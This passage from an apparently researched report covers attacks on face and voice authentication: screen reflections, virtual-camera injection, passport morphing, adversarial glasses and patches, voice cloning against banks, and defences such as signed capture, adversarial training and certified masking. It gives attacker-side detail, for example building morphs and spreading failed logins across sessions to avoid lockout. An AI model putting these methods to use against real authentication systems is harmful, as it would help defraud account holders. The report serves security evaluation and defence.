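The result is much less impressive given the middle column, which shows that the models accepted about nine in ten or more of the faces on a laptop screen before anyone added a reflection. Such a face is already a presentation attack. The three models were therefore poor at detecting screens, while the best algorithms in NIST's test caught almost all pictures of photographs and screens. Two of the three models also rejected more frames with the reflection than without it.

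Fitzsimmons and Czajka treat faces shown on a laptop as stand-ins for live people and argue that tests with real people would lead to the same conclusions. Their experiment cannot show this, because a liveness check measures the properties that distinguish a real face from a screen.

The paper's headline figure for face matching is that ArcFace accepted 32.75% of frames as somebody else, at a false match rate of 5%. But in most of those frames, ArcFace matched a third person, neither the attacker nor the target. The next table shows how often the attack impersonated the chosen target.

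| Face recognition model | Matched the target, false match rate 5% | Matched the target, false match rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 5.52% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 7.26% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 2.84% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 0% |

These averages cover weak reflections as well as strong ones, so an attacker who found the best setting would probably do better. With buffalo_l, 27 of the 100 videos contained at least one frame that matched the target at a 1% false match rate. That would matter for a system that accepts a user based on a single frame. But that rate is a hundred times NIST's limit for government services, and the researchers did not test a stricter one.

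The morph detectors, which look for photographs blended from two people, missed between 16% and 61% of the frames when set to flag no more than 3% of genuine pictures. Two of the four detectors caught all 100 ordinary digital morphs, but one missed 40% of them and another missed them all.

The paper gives a separate rate for each of the three checks but no rate for frames that passed all of them. If the results were independent, about 1% to 4% of frames would have matched the target on buffalo_l, passed as live and escaped the morph detector. The reflection trick is cheap, and developers should add it to their tests. It might work at an unattended kiosk with an ordinary camera, but nobody has shown that it works for a live attacker or against a phone that measures depth.

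### Feeding images in behind the camera

An injection attack inserts data between the sensor and the program that processes its signal, as Carta shows in *Injection attack* (2025). One way to do this is with a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. Ngan and colleagues note that virtual and real cameras can be hard to tell apart on personal devices.

The liveness check still runs, but on data the attacker has chosen. A sharp video of the real customer has neither the paper grain of a printed photo nor the pixel grid of a filmed screen. If the app asks the user to turn their head, the attacker can turn his own while a program puts the customer's face over his. Coloured flashes are harder to get past, because the program must also work out how each flash would light the face, without a noticeable delay.

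Effective liveness detection may push attackers toward injection. Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* reports Carta's view that good systems easily spot a screen held up to the camera, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera. Injection also scales better, because an attacker can automate it once a method works, whereas a person has to hold up each mask or photograph.

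One defence is device attestation. A protected part of the phone signs a statement about the phone's software, and the bank's server uses it to decide whether the operating system and the app are genuine. Signed capture goes further and protects each picture. The server sends a fresh random number *r*, and the camera returns the image with a signature

σ = Sign(k, H(image), r)

where *k* is a secret key inside the camera hardware and *H* condenses the image into a short fingerprint that changes if any pixel changes. The server checks σ with a matching public key. If someone replaces the image, the signature no longer fits, and if someone sends an old signed image, the number is wrong.

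A valid signature shows which camera took a picture, but not what was in front of it. An attacker could film a screen with a genuine signing camera, so the system still needs a liveness check. Many customers also don't have a camera that signs its images. Experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* say that having the camera's own software sign images is technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon, because many webcams and built-in cameras have no protection. A service that accepts logins from any laptop has to rely on weaker evidence of an attack, such as unusual timing or traces of a virtual camera.

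### Standards for injection tests

Testing for injection is much newer than testing for masks. The European standards body CEN published its technical specification, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024. Biometric Update reports that in July 2026 it was still the only formal specification in use for proving resistance to injection. ETSI, another European standards body, has a broader specification for identity checks, TS 119 461, which already requires providers to test for injection and document the results.

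The international version, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the CEN text. ISO's *Information technology — Biometrics — Biometric data injection attack detection* listed it as a working draft in mid-2026. The drafters expect to score attacks by their complexity and by how hard they are to detect and block, and they are discussing a minimum list of methods that every test should include. ISO gave the work to a joint group from biometrics and computer security because the problem involves both fields, as Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* explains. The testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification in June 2026. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) gives 2027 as the planned date for the ISO standard.

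Both documents leave out presentation attacks, which are shown to the sensor and covered by ISO/IEC 30107. Neither covers how to evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, although attestation and signed capture depend on them. A buyer who wants assurance about the whole route from face to server therefore needs a presentation attack test, an injection test and a security review of the signing hardware.

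### One passport photograph, two people

Liveness detection at a border gate does not stop a morphing attack, because the attacker presents his own live face. In the usual scenario, a wanted man and an accomplice with no criminal record blend their photographs. The accomplice applies for a passport with the blended photograph, and the passport office issues a genuine document. The wanted man then takes it to an automatic gate, where it passes every check for forgery and the photograph in its chip resembles him closely enough to match.

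The blending takes a few steps. Software marks matching points on the two faces, such as the corners of the eyes, and divides each face into small triangles between those points. It stretches the triangles until the two faces have the same shape, then mixes the colours at each pixel *p*:

M(p) = (1 − α) · A(p) + α · B(p)

where *A* and *B* are the reshaped photographs and α is the weight of the second person. Ferrara and Franco (2022), in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*, explain that the morph must look like the accomplice to the official who accepts it and also match both people at the gate. Giving the accomplice more weight helps with the official, and such a morph can still contain enough of the other person to fool commercial face recognition. Automatic blending often leaves double edges or ghostly hair, but careful retouching removes many of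 them. Printing and scanning hides more.

A little geometry shows why one picture can match two people. Suppose their templates have a cosine score of *c* with each other, and the morph's template lies exactly halfway between them. Its score with each person is then

s = √((1 + c) / 2)

For two unrelated people, *c* is about 0 and *s* is about 0.71. If they look somewhat alike, with *c* at 0.3, *s* rises to 0.81. For one network in Kim and colleagues' tests, a score of about 0.52 was enough for a match at a false match rate of one in a million. Real morphs score lower because blended pixels do not produce an exact halfway template and the gate compares the passport with a new picture. But their scores can fall well below these values and still pass, especially if the criminal chooses an accomplice who resembles him.

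*Face Recognition Systems under Morphing Attacks* (Scherhag, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two people's faces were morphed into one image. The commercial program used accepted scores above 0.5, a threshold that gave a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The two people scored 0.03 against each other, but different photographs of them scored between 0.75 and 0.94 against the morph.

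Experts warned about the problem in 2004, and an ISO standard listed it as a vulnerability in 2009, according to *Face Morphing Attacks* (Busch, Caillebotte and colleagues, 2019). Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni gave the first demonstration in *The Magic Passport* (2014). They made about a dozen morphs with free image-editing software and showed that commercial face recognition could match a single blended photograph to both people in it. The set was too small to give a reliable success rate, but it showed that two people could share a passport.

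### How well can software detect a morph?

Some detectors look for traces of blending in the suspect photograph alone. Others compare it with a second, trusted photograph, such as one taken at the gate. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, report that single-photo detectors can work well on morphs from a program they were trained on, but often do very badly on morphs from an unfamiliar one. Two-photo detectors are more consistent because they compare the identity of the faces and depend less on the traces left by any one program.

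NIST's latest figures are encouraging, but detectors still miss many morphs. In May 2026, Mei Ngan told a European workshop that a leading two-photo detector would catch about 72% of morphs with one false alarm per hundred genuine photographs, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. At an airport with 20,000 travellers a day, that detector would raise about 200 false alarms and still miss more than a quarter of morphs. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and investigating flagged cases afterwards. NIST's *FATE MORPH*, last updated in January 2026, compares detectors at a stricter setting of three false alarms per thousand.

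Over seven years, leading developers of ordinary face recognition software sharply reduced how often it fails to recognise genuine users, but its vulnerability to morphs fell little, if at all. NIST measures that vulnerability by how often a morph matches both people whose faces it combines, at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. Developers train the software to recognise a person despite ageing, a new hairstyle or poor light, and that tolerance also helps a morph match. NIST hopes that models able to tell twins apart would solve much of the problem.

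Investigators can also try to undo the blend. If the photograph in the passport is M = (1 − α)A + αB, and the live traveller supplies *B*, then

A = (M − αB) / (1 − α)

gives an estimate of the accomplice's face. If the traveller is the true owner, subtracting his face should leave more or less the same face. In practice nobody knows α, and the live picture has a different pose and different light, so researchers train networks to do the job. NIST has added a test of this method to its evaluation.

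A passport office that keeps earlier photographs can also search them for signs of a morph. When someone renews a passport, the search should return their old picture with a very high score. With a morph, the score tends to be somewhat lower, and the search sometimes finds both contributors. Age or poor picture quality can also lower a score, so an official still has to investigate.

### Taking the photograph at the passport office

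The most effective remedy is to stop applicants from supplying their own photographs. If an official takes the picture, the accomplice cannot submit a morph. Ngan and Grother rank this above unattended photo booths, which need a liveness check to stop someone holding up a morph on a tablet. Busch and colleagues warn that even an office with live capture has to watch for a well-made mask of a morphed face. Liveness detection is therefore useful against morphs at enrolment rather than at the gate, which the criminal reaches months or years later.

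In 2019, Norway and Sweden took passport photographs in person, while most European countries still accepted pictures supplied by applicants. Switching to live capture does not change passports already in use. Busch and colleagues expected border guards to keep seeing morphed photographs in European passports for at least ten years after a switch, and in passports from other countries for longer. If a passport also stores fingerprints, a guard who suspects a morph can check those instead.

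## Can recognition systems be made robust to optimised inputs?

Liveness checks offer little protection against patterned glasses, so developers have also tried to make the recognition model harder to fool. The two main methods work fairly well against faint changes spread over a whole picture, but much less well against a strong change in a small area, which is what glasses and stickers produce. For a bank, the design of the login around the model currently matters more than these methods.

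### Training a model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model while they train it. For each picture *x* of a person *y*, a program looks for the change δ that raises the model's error L the most without exceeding a limit ε. The developers then adjust the model's parameters θ to reduce the error on the altered picture. The whole procedure aims at

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

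Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the program takes several gradient steps and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit. A typical limit is 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel.

Making a recognition system more robust usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Kilany and Mahfouz report that retraining ArcFace and CosFace this way made them harder to attack but less accurate on unaltered faces, because it distorted the arrangement of the templates. Later versions of the method reduce this loss of accuracy.

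### Averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing changes how a trained model gives its answer. The system makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. This allows a mathematical guarantee, called a certificate. *Position* (2025), which argues that certificates do not yet make a model secure, gives the usual formula. If the most common answer has probability p₁ and the second most common has p₂, no change shorter than

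R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The guarantee covers every attack within that length, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

However, the permitted length, R, is short. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 1, and the model gives the right answer on 99.9% of the noisy copies. R is then about 3.1. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and frames that cover 6.5% of the picture change about 9,800 of them. Changing each of those by half its range produces a change of length about 50, far outside the guarantee.

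Smoothing is also slow. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), certifying one picture requires running the model thousands to tens of thousands of times, and the certificate still has a chance, usually below 0.1%, of being wrong.

### How both defences did against the eyeglasses

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik tested the two methods against the 2016 attack. They drew frames onto digital photographs of ten people and used a full copy of each defended model to optimise the frames so that the model would misidentify the wearer. The undefended model correctly identified 98.94% of the test pictures when there was no attack.

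The most robust adversarially trained model was less than 70% accurate even without an attack, and less than 40% accurate under a strong one. Smoothing did worse, with accuracy falling below 20% under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

The defences worked against the attacks they were built for. Attacks that changed every pixel by up to 8 levels made the undefended model get every picture wrong, while a model trained on gradually stronger attacks still got 73.62% right. But the defended models were trained to tolerate small changes across the whole picture, which did not prepare them for an attacker who designs glasses and can change a few thousand pixels by any amount.

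Wu and colleagues therefore trained models on a different attack. A program moves a grey rectangle, covering about 10% of the picture, over the face to find where it raises the model's error the most. It then fills the rectangle with colours chosen by gradient steps, and the model learns to recognise the person anyway. The researchers reasoned that the rectangle didn't have to look like glasses, because most wearable attacks cover part of the face, whatever their shape.

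Models trained this way resisted the glasses far better than either of the others. The researchers also tested square patches designed to make the model misidentify a face as a chosen person's. The table shows how often the model still identified the correct person.

| Share of the picture covered | No defence | Training on faint changes | Smoothing | Training on rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
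| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% | 98.83% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 61.99% | 98.72% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 36.26% | 97.83% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 24.68% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 16.02% | 24.19% |

With small patches, the two older defences were worse than no defence. Training on rectangles did not reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures and worked well against patches up to about twice the size of the training rectangle, but most of the protection was gone at a patch size of 25%. A real person wearing a pattern would probably succeed less often than these simulated attacks, because the pattern also has to work after printing and while the head moves.

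### FaceSec: the same defence against other objects

Tong and Vorobeychik later tested this defence more widely with Chen and other colleagues in *FACESEC*. They retrained five models, including FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace, on rectangles. Each model could recognise 100 people. The researchers then attacked the models with digital versions of glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask printed with a grid of 128 coloured blocks.

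The masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five models. On VGGFace, the design that Wu and colleagues had used, retraining worked fairly well against glasses and stickers but not against masks. On FaceNet, it cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. A mask covers more of the face than the rectangle used in training, which may explain the result on most models, though not on FaceNet. An operator who has tested a model against glasses therefore knows little about how well it would resist a mask attack.

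The team also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the model's architecture (the design of its network) or its training pictures. An attacker who did not know the architecture built the pattern on an ensemble of the four other architectures. The figures below are dodging success rates against models without the defence.

| Model and attack | Attacker knows neither | Training pictures only | Architecture only | Both |
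|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| FaceNet, glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| VGGFace, glasses | 23% | 28% | 70% | 99% |
| Largest ArcFace, glasses | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| Largest ArcFace, mask | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |

Knowing the network's architecture helped an attacker far more than having its training pictures. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because an attacker without the training pictures still had other photographs of the same 100 people from the same large collection. A company can gain some protection by not revealing which network it uses, but the number of well-known designs is limited, and an attacker can prepare a pattern for each.

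Systems that compare templates were easier to dodge than these fixed-list models. Glasses designed without knowledge of the target worked 79% of the time on a template version of VGGFace and 54% on FaceNet, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Some of that success may come simply from covering part of the face.

Other attacks generate a new face to fool the system, rather than altering a photograph or putting something on a real face. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) describes one such attack. Several adversarially trained face models resisted it, but one robust model did not.

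### Guarantees against patches

Training on rectangles gives no guarantee, since an attacker may find a pattern that the training missed. *PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a defence that does give a guarantee for some pictures. It hides parts of the picture with a set of masks, placed so that any patch up to a given size falls entirely under at least one mask.

The system runs the model once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they don't, it checks each minority answer by keeping the mask that produced it and running the model again with every other mask added in turn. It accepts the minority answer only if all these second-round answers agree with it. If it accepts none, it returns the majority answer.

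To see why this works, suppose the model gives the right answer *y* for a clean picture *x* under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ M₁ ⊙ M₂) = y, for all masks M₁ and M₂

where ⊙ means applying a mask. An attacker now adds a patch. One mask hides it completely, so the model's answer under that mask is right and stays right whatever else the system hides. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round, because one of the second masks also hides the patch and brings back the right answer. The argument holds for any pattern the attacker prints, even if he knows exactly how the defence works.

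Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, report PatchCleanser's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures of animals and objects. The defence lowered accuracy without an attack only slightly, from 84.8% to 83.9%. But its guarantee against a patch covering 2% of the picture held for only 62.1% of the pictures, and for 59.0% when the patch covered 3%. The number of mask pairs also grows quickly with the number of masks, reaching 630 for 36 masks.

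Lyu and colleagues propose a faster method that uses a single round of masks, and they report a guarantee for 75.5% of pictures against patches covering 2% of the picture. The method selects an answer that appears a set number of times. It is unclear what stops an attacker from making a wrong answer appear exactly that often, so PatchCleanser's lower figures are the safer guide.

These results probably overstate how well the defence would work on faces. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena and Verma, 2026) found that PatchCleanser could guarantee correct recognition of only 1.7% to 4.8% of traffic signs, because one mask can hide the small symbol that distinguishes two signs. Training the network on masked pictures raised the best figure from 4.8% to 60.0%. Two similar faces may likewise differ mainly in an area that one mask hides.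 Eyeglass frames are harder still to defend against because they run around both eyes. They cover only 6.5% of the picture, but a rectangle large enough to hide them would also hide the eyes.

A certificate also describes test pictures known to be clean. *MRCert* (2026) includes a proof that this kind of masking cannot certify a picture again once a patch has changed the undefended model's answer. The mask that hides the patch restores the original answer, so the answers under different masks don't all match the changed answer. An operator therefore can't use the certificate to vouch for a picture submitted with a login.

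### Guarantees for templates and voices

Most certificates concern a model that picks one answer from a list, but a banking app compares two templates. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive a guarantee that fits this case better. Their system computes a template for many noisy copies of a picture and averages them. Let Ŝ measure how well the model's templates survive noise:

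Ŝ = ½ · (1 + average cosine between the noisy templates and the clean one)

For any change of length at most ε, the smoothed template of the altered picture then has a cosine score with the clean template of at least

2Φ( Φ⁻¹(Ŝ) − ε/σ ) − 1

If Ŝ is 0.99, this guaranteed score is 0.93 for a change of length σ/2, but only 0.26 for a change of length 2σ.

Protecting a login requires quite a high guaranteed score. Suppose two people's templates are at right angles and the system accepts scores above 0.52. To be sure the attacker isn't accepted as the victim, the attacker's template must stay within about 31 degrees of where it started, which requires a guaranteed score of about 0.85. With Ŝ at 0.99, the bound guarantees that score only for changes shorter than about 0.9σ. That may be useful against faint noise in an injected picture, but it is far from enough against glasses. Xia and colleagues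 tested general-purpose image networks, not face recognition.

Korzh, Karimov and colleagues believe that their paper, *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*, provides the first certificates for speaker recognition. These certificates guarantee that a disturbance below a certain magnitude cannot change which enrolled speaker is the closest match. The method averages templates over up to 100,000 noisy copies of each recording. This averaging raised the equal error rate of an ECAPA-TDNN model from 0.34% to 0.89%. Certifying one three-second recording took about two minutes with that model and about 30 seconds with a second model.

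The guarantees cover only tiny disturbances. At the default settings, the published curves extend to a total length of roughly 0.005, on a scale where sound samples run from −1 to 1. A disturbance of that length, spread evenly over the 48,000 samples in three seconds of speech, changes each sample by about 0.00002, less than the smallest step in an ordinary 16-bit recording. In practice, the smoothed model withstood much larger disturbances than its certificate covered, but it might have resisted a stronger attack less well.

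The method doesn't apply directly to one-to-one verification, because the proof needs the two closest enrolled speakers. It also doesn't help against cloned voices, since a clone is a new recording rather than a slightly altered one. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) also notes that existing certificates generally cannot verify spoof detectors against synthetic speech.

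### Detecting altered speech

Another option is to leave the verifier as it is and look for signs that someone has altered the input. Cleaning the audio is one way to do this. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) reports that removing optimised disturbances from speech reduces their effect on speaker recognition. Many detectors use this by computing the match score twice, before and after a cleaning step C, and raising an alarm if the difference

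|S(x) − S(C(x))|

is large. Ordinary speech should score about the same both times, while an optimised recording should lose much of its score.

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, point out that when researchers test such detectors, they often assume the attacker built the recording against the same verifier the detector uses. The score of a recording built against another model may change by a different amount, and the detectors make many more errors on unfamiliar data.

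The team collected about 630,000 altered recordings, roughly 800 hours of sound, for a broader test. They played most of them through three loudspeakers and recorded them on three phones 30 centimetres away in a soundproof studio. They also trained a network to imitate the effect of playback and used it when computing the disturbance. This raised the attack's success rate after playback by an average of 17.8 percentage points, to at least 33.5%, so a bank can't rely on the distortion from playing a recording aloud to stop the attack.

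Their own detector learns only from genuine speech. A network turns each recording into a list of numbers h(x), and training looks for a small ball, with centre *c* and radius *R*, that contains nearly all the genuine recordings. The detector raises an alarm if

‖h(x) − c‖ > R

The detector is trained without any examples of attacks, so it can't become too specialised in one kind. The developers also trained it to treat clean audiobook recordings and noisy online videos alike, so that it wouldn't mistake the effects of a poor microphone for an attack. Its equal error rate, the point at which it wrongly flags genuine recordings as often as it misses altered ones, was 11.2%, which was 8.6 percentage points lower than the comparison method's. At that setting, a bank with 10,000 genuine callers a day would wrongly flag about 1,120 of them and miss about one altered recording in nine.

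Wang and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about the verifier but did not describe an attacker who knows the detector. He would look for a disturbance that satisfies both conditions at once:

S(x + δ) ≥ τ and ‖h(x + δ) − c‖ ≤ R

An attacker who has a copy of the detector can follow its gradient just as he follows the verifier's. Fooling both is harder but often still possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences for object detectors and concludes that attackers who know a defence can substantially bypass it. One defence that detects and removes patches was easy to get around. Another held up because it relies on properties that a patch needs to work. Defences with a random element were also harder to attack, since the gradient changes on every run. A detection rate measured only on old attacks is best read as an upper bound on the rate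 against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

An attacker outside the system needs information or repeated attempts, and the operator can restrict both without changing the model. If the server returns only a yes or no, an attacker can't use the method that rebuilds a matching voice from 50 scores.

Hiding a system's scores does not stop attacks that transfer from other models. In FaceSec, the attackers who knew nothing about their target sent it no queries.

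A limit on failed attempts helps against both kinds, but an attacker can get around a simple one. If a banking app locks after five failures and resets the count whenever the customer logs in, an attacker can try four times after each login and make 50 attempts over 13 logins. The bank needs to count failures over weeks as well as within one session. It also needs a limit across accounts, because a stranger who tries his own voice once against each of 100,000 accounts should match several by chance, without any account recording more than one failure.

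Strict limits on failed attempts also let anyone who can reach a customer's login lock her out by failing on purpose. The bank must therefore offer another way in, which attackers can then target.

### Protecting stored templates

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled version that changes completely if a single letter changes. Hashing doesn't work for templates, because two pictures of the same person never give identical numbers. Encryption protects a template while it is stored on a disk, but most systems have to decrypt it for each comparison. Some forms of encryption allow comparison without decryption, but they need more computing.

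Another approach stores a transformed template that the operator can replace. Suppose each customer gets a secret random rotation Q, and the system stores Q*t* in place of *t*. Rotating two lists of numbers in the same way leaves the angle between them unchanged:

cos(Q*a*, Q*t*) = cos(*a*, *t*)

The system can compare templates rotated by a matrix Q without losing accuracy. A thief who steals only the rotated template, Q*t*, can't feed it to an inversion network trained on ordinary templates and expect to recover the customer's face. After a breach, the operator picks a new rotation, and the stolen templates no longer match anything. But if the thief also steals Q, he can undo the rotation exactly, so the operator has to store Q separately, for instance on the customer's phone.

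A rotation gives no protection against an attacker who has a copy of the customer's face or voice, because the system applies the right rotation to the copy and finds a match.

### Does it help to combine biometrics?

Requiring both a face and a voice means an attacker has to fool two systems. If he has a 10% chance with one and a 5% chance with the other, and the two are independent, he gets through 0.5% of the time. Genuine customers also have to pass both checks, so if each check refuses 3% of them, the two together will refuse about 6%.

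The benefit of checking both face and voice depends on how the system combines the results. Many designs add the scores, because this gives the fewest errors with zero-effort impostors, who don't try to imitate the customer. Suppose a bank requires an average of 0.5. An attacker whose optimised recording scores 0.95 then needs a face score of just 0.05, which a stranger could easily have. Requiring a minimum score for each check prevents this. Accepting either the face or the voice is more convenient but lets the attacker choose the weaker check. The chances of fooling the two checks are also seldom independent, since a single video of the customer contains both her face and her voice.

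### A key on the phone, or a voice on a server

The safest common design doesn't send the biometric to the bank at all. When the customer registers her phone, a protected chip creates a secret key *k* and gives the bank the matching public key. At each login, the bank sends a random number *r*. The phone checks her face or fingerprint, and if it matches, the chip returns the signature

Sign(k, r)

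The bank verifies this with the public key. It never receives a picture, a template or a score.

An attacker with a perfect copy of a customer's face still can't log in from his own computer, because he doesn't have the private key stored on her phone. He has to steal the phone and then fool its sensor within the few attempts it allows before asking for a PIN. If he breaks into the bank's database, he finds only public keys, which he can't use to sign logins. An attack on one phone opens only one customer's account, so he has to start again for the next.

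Voice login by telephone lacks all of these protections. Anyone can call, claim to be any customer and play any sound into the line. The bank can't control the microphone or verify that the caller used one. Its server holds the templates of everyone enrolled, and an attacker who finds a method that works on one customer can use an automatic dialler to try it on thousands. Biometric login on a phone can therefore be much safer than voice login to a bank, even if the phone's sensor is no better than the bank's software.

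The key can also be bypassed. On many phones, someone who has watched the owner type her PIN can use it instead of her face, or to enrol his own. Banks also have to let customers register a new phone after losing the old one. If a caller can do that with just a voice and a date of birth, an attacker can register his own phone without needing the original key.

### You cannot change your face

A common objection to biometrics is that a person can replace a stolen password but not a stolen face. This is true, and it is a serious problem for voices. A good clone of someone's voice will work, or nearly work, on every service that compares voices remotely, and they can't change their voice to make the clone out of date.

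The objection assumes, however, that a face has to stay secret like a password, when most people's faces are already on the internet and anyone in the street can photograph them. A system that relied on nobody having a picture of the customer would be insecure before any theft. The difficulty of presenting a copy to a particular sensor protects the customer, and on a phone the attacker also needs the key, which she can replace. If she loses her phone, the bank cancels the old public key, she registers a new phone with the same face, and the thief's copy is no more useful than a photograph of her.

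Fingerprints are harder to collect than faces, though people leave them on things they touch, and a person whose print has leaked can enrol another finger. A copied print is a lasting danger if a remote server accepts it as sufficient proof of identity, but a much smaller one if it only unlocks a key stored on a device the owner carries.

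## Which attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

Criminals have beaten live face recognition with stolen photographs, edited selfies and face-swapping software, and journalists have passed voice login checks with cloned speech. Nearly all of these attacks were on services that judge a face or voice remotely, not on phones that use a face to unlock a cryptographic key. None of the reports describes patterned glasses or computed noise. The largest losses involved no biometric system; the criminals deceived a person who could authorise payments.

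### Journalists' tests of voice logins

In May 2017, the BBC reported that its journalist Dan Simmons had let his non-identical twin, Joe, try to get into his HSBC account by imitating his voice on the telephone. The system rejected Joe seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt. Joe could see the balance and recent transactions and was offered the option to move money between accounts, but he could not withdraw any. A colleague then deliberately failed the voice check 20 times in 12 minutes, and the system did not lock the account.

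One success in eight attempts suggests a chance of very roughly 12.5% per attempt. If attempts were independent, a caller would have a 93% chance of getting in within 20 attempts and a 33% chance within three. HSBC afterwards announced a limit of three attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*. The estimate is crude because it rests on a single success and a mimic improves with practice.

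By 2023, a cloned voice could pass some voice authentication checks. Motherboard's *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice* describes how Joseph Cox cloned his own voice with a free online service and used it to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 523* records that a Guardian journalist did the same with Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare service, in March 2023. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* adds that the Australian Taxation Office used a voice tool from the same supplier, Nuance. Shari Vahl later got into her accounts at two more British banks, as she reported for the BBC in *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*.

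| Service | Voice | What else the caller used |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Twin's imitation | Account details and date of birth |
| Lloyds Bank | Clone from about five minutes of speech | Date of birth |
| Centrelink | Clone from a few minutes of speech | Customer reference number |
| Santander and Halifax | Clone from a radio interview | The customer's registered phone |

These tests show that the live systems could accept a clone, but not how often they would. Each journalist attacked an account with its owner's help. Cox failed several times before he succeeded, and most of the cloning services he tried had trouble with his British accent. Newspapers may also have published fewer tests in which the bank caught every clone, because those would have made weaker stories.

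Vahl's voice clone worked even through an ordinary tablet speaker, so poor sound quality was no protection. The registered phone was a more serious obstacle, since a thief would have had to steal it and keep it unlocked. The voice login mainly gave her information, but criminals can use that to deceive the customer. Vahl mentions a woman who trusted a fraudulent caller because he knew about her recent transactions.

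### Bought photographs and a Chinese tax platform

The clearest early crime against a biometric system was a tax fraud in Shanghai. Prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, whose shell company had issued fake tax invoices since 2018. The group had to pass a face check to register on the government's platform. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that they bought high-definition photographs and personal details on the black market and animated the faces to nod, blink and open their mouths. They then used a modified phone to send the video to the platform in place of the live camera feed.

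This injection attack beat a system that required a moving face, years before face-swapping software became common. The amounts written on the fake invoices totaled 500 million yuan, or about $76 million. A company can use a fake invoice to claim costs it never had, so the tax lost would be only a fraction of that total.

The Shanghai reporter 袁 wrote in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (2021) that the group had also used the method outside the tax platform, to help other people get past face checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps.

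Some attacks are much simpler. In Wenzhou in 2025, local government employees clocked in for absent colleagues by holding up printed masks of the colleagues' faces to an attendance system, according to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). A good liveness check would probably have stopped them.

### Malware that asks for a face

GoldPickaxe, malware that the security company Group-IB described in February 2024, was built to collect the face recordings that criminals need to get into particular people's bank accounts. It posed as Thai government apps, asked users to record a video of their face and photograph their identity card, and intercepted their text messages. Thailand announced a policy on face checks in banking in March 2023 and enforced it by July. Group-IB found the first traces of GoldPickaxe in early October, which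 suggests that the criminals adapted within about three months.

There is good evidence that the malware collected face scans, but less evidence that criminals used them to log in. Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* says its researchers had seen no documented case of anyone using the stolen data to enter an account. They suspected that criminals were making face-swapped videos and using their own phones to submit them to banking apps. The Thai police confirmed that criminals were installing banking apps on their own devices and using captured face scans to pass the face checks. In Vietnam, a victim lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan in a malicious app, but Group-IB had no direct evidence that the app was GoldPickaxe.

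The malware was active again in July 2026. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an advisory from the Bangladeshi government's computer security team, describes a new Android version, one sample of which listed 118 banking apps to target. Based on security companies' estimates, the advisory puts the average loss at $1,700 per successful case and the total at $3 million or more a year in one region. These figures would imply at least about 1,800 successful cases a year there.

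It is hard to say how many of those losses depended on a stolen face, because the same malware can also show the criminals the victim's screen and record the phone's PIN. It can even switch off the phone's face recognition so that the owner has to type the PIN, which lets the criminals bypass the phone's biometric check without having to fool it.

### Accounts and certificates in other people's names

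In May 2024, the Dutch finance minister answered questions in parliament about a news story on criminals who copied people's faces and emptied their accounts. The minister said the incident had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën*, 2024).

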